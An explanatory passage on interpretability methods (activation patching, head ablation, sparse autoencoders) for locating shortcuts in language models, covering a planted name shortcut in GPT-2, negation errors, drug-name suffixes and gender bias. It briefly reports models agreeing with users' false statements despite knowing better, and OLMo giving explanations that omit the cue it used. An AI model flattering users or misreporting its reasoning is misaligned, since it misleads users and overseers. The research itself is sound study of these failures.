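The patched components left 8.5 points unexplained on positive reviews and 5.2 on negative ones. Other heads may account for some of this, but the components' effects on accuracy also don't add up the way their effects on the score do. Suppose *d* is 1.0 for a positive review, and two sets of components each lower it by 0.7 when they receive the bad actor's name. Patching either set alone leaves the answer correct, but patching both makes it wrong. Each set would then explain none of the lost accuracy, although each causes half of the change in the score. If *d* started at 0.5, patching either set alone would make the answer wrong, and their shares of the lost accuracy would add up to 200%.

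Eshuijs and colleagues also switched off the heads they had identified. A conflicting name then lowered accuracy by 6 points instead of about 30, and accuracy with the original names hardly changed. The heads therefore contributed little to classifying ordinary reviews, at least on average.

Switching off the heads removed about 80% of the loss, more than patching had reproduced. The two results can differ because patching gives the new name only to the chosen components, while switching off the heads removes their contribution and leaves the rest of the network to process the new name. The encoding and forgetting contributions of a block of layers can differ for a similar reason. Switching off a head also removes everything else it does, so the check on original names is essential.

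The important heads differed between training runs, so anyone who retrains the model has to search for them again. Eshuijs and colleagues also developed Head-based Token Attribution, which traces the label information in such heads back to particular words. This can help find a name that the model may be using as a shortcut, even if nobody has labelled it.

In some models, switching off heads works much less well. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies how Pythia-1B, a model with 128 heads, follows the labels in its prompt's examples even when they conflict with the meaning of the words. Patching the four most effective heads reversed 87.6% of the effect, and patching eight reversed more than 100%. But switching off the heads that seemed to add most to the wrong answer's score left the effect in place and reduced accuracy on control prompts, so those heads evidently promoted labels in general.

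Backup heads are another possible reason. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when researchers remove the heads that read a piece of information, other heads that read the same information largely compensate. If so, a small effect from removing a head doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it.

### Larger models and shortcuts nobody planted

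GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and a planted name may be easier to trace than a shortcut that a model picked up by itself. Several studies from 2026 looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) examined Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they moved every name to another option's description, a version they had fine-tuned chose the option with the right name and the wrong description on 58.8% of 951 questions.

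Laya computes each option's score at a marker token placed before the option. On a sample of 320 questions, blocking attention from the markers to the names in four of the 28 layers reduced the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the names in their original places barely changed, going from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question or to other options had no effect.

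Unlike in GPT-2, no small set of heads was responsible. Switching off a single head changed the result by at most 8.8 points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. How much attention a head paid to the names was unrelated to its causal effect (rank correlation 0.01), so the attention weights would not have revealed which heads mattered.

Khan and colleagues also trained two versions of Laya on data in which some names had been moved or replaced, so that the description decided the answer. These models followed the name on only 11% and 16% of the sampled questions, but when the researchers blocked attention to the descriptions, the figures rose to between 56% and 58%. The models still processed the names, but information from the descriptions normally outweighed them. A model can therefore be accurate on conflicting examples and still contain the shortcut.

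In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that six open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, had learned a shortcut that no one had planted. For a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the models often preferred "frog". They answered 92% to 97% of prompts without negation correctly, but only 45% to 58% of those with it. Adding the negation still moved the scores towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases, so it did affect the computation.

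To find where accuracy was lost, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention heads from moving information to the last token in every layer from a chosen one onward. This raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed close to its usual level. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the best starting layer using the same prompts.

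The harmful attention in Llama was around layer 17, but attention around layer 14 was necessary for handling negation correctly. An intervention that starts a few layers too early can therefore make the model handle negation worse. Across saved versions of another model, OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and later partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut comes from pre-training.

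A third example comes from medicine, where drug names often have standard endings, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models infer a drug's properties from the ending of its name alone. They copied activations from prompts with an invented drug such as "dimicillin" into prompts with a meaningless word such as "dimiglimto". In both OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, copying had the strongest effect at the end of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and then at the last token of the prompt in later layers.

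This resembles the route in GPT-2, where an early MLP processes the name and late heads use the result. But the ending of a real drug's name is a legitimate clue to its class. It becomes a shortcut when the drug doesn't exist, or when the question is about a fact specific to one drug. For example, OLMo attributed the mechanism of naphazoline to antazoline.

The models' explanations were little help. Mo and colleagues asked OLMo to explain its answers about 70 real drugs that it recognised mainly by their endings. It chose the right definition for 56 but mentioned the ending in only three of those 56 explanations.

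Tracing behaviour to individual heads becomes harder in still larger models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) investigates why models agree with users' false statements. At 32 billion parameters and above, patching heads one at a time required too much compute. In Llama-3.1-70B, switching off 57 heads that seemed to be involved had no more effect than switching off random heads, although patching still worked.

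### Learned features instead of heads

A single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations *h* as a much longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros:

*z* = σ(*W* *h* + *b*), and *h* ≈ *V* *z* + *c*

where σ is a nonlinear function and the other letters stand for learned weights. Each entry of *z* is a "feature", and people try to name it by looking at the texts that activate it.

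Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used such features to study a gender shortcut. The task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography, using training data in which gender went with profession. They ranked the features by their weight in a sparse linear model of the label, picked out those related to gender by hand (41 to 59 per model) and set them to zero. The table shows accuracy in the worst group:

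| Language model | Classifier trained on skewed data | Gender features removed | Removed, then classifier retrained | Classifier trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 24.4% | 75.8% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.1% | 50.5% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.4% | 69.8% | 91.5% | 90.5% |

Removing the features recovered 77% of the accuracy lost relative to the classifier trained on balanced data for Pythia, 53% for Gemma-2-2B and 69% for Gemma-2-9B. Retraining recovered nearly all of the rest, probably because the old classifier had given the remaining features unsuitable weights. The method therefore works on models much larger than GPT-2, but the shortcut was in a small classifier on top of the language model, so the result is more like last-layer retraining than finding a shortcut deep inside a network.

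Learned features can also be hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 negation prompts. They found features that clearly promoted the right answer for only eight of the prompts. For the other prompts, the features had no clear meaning, or the effect came from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

A feature may track something other than what its name suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many features that are more active on reasoning text are better explained by its typical wording than by reasoning itself. Similarly, a feature labelled "gender" might respond only to pronouns, so the classifier could still use first names after the feature is removed.
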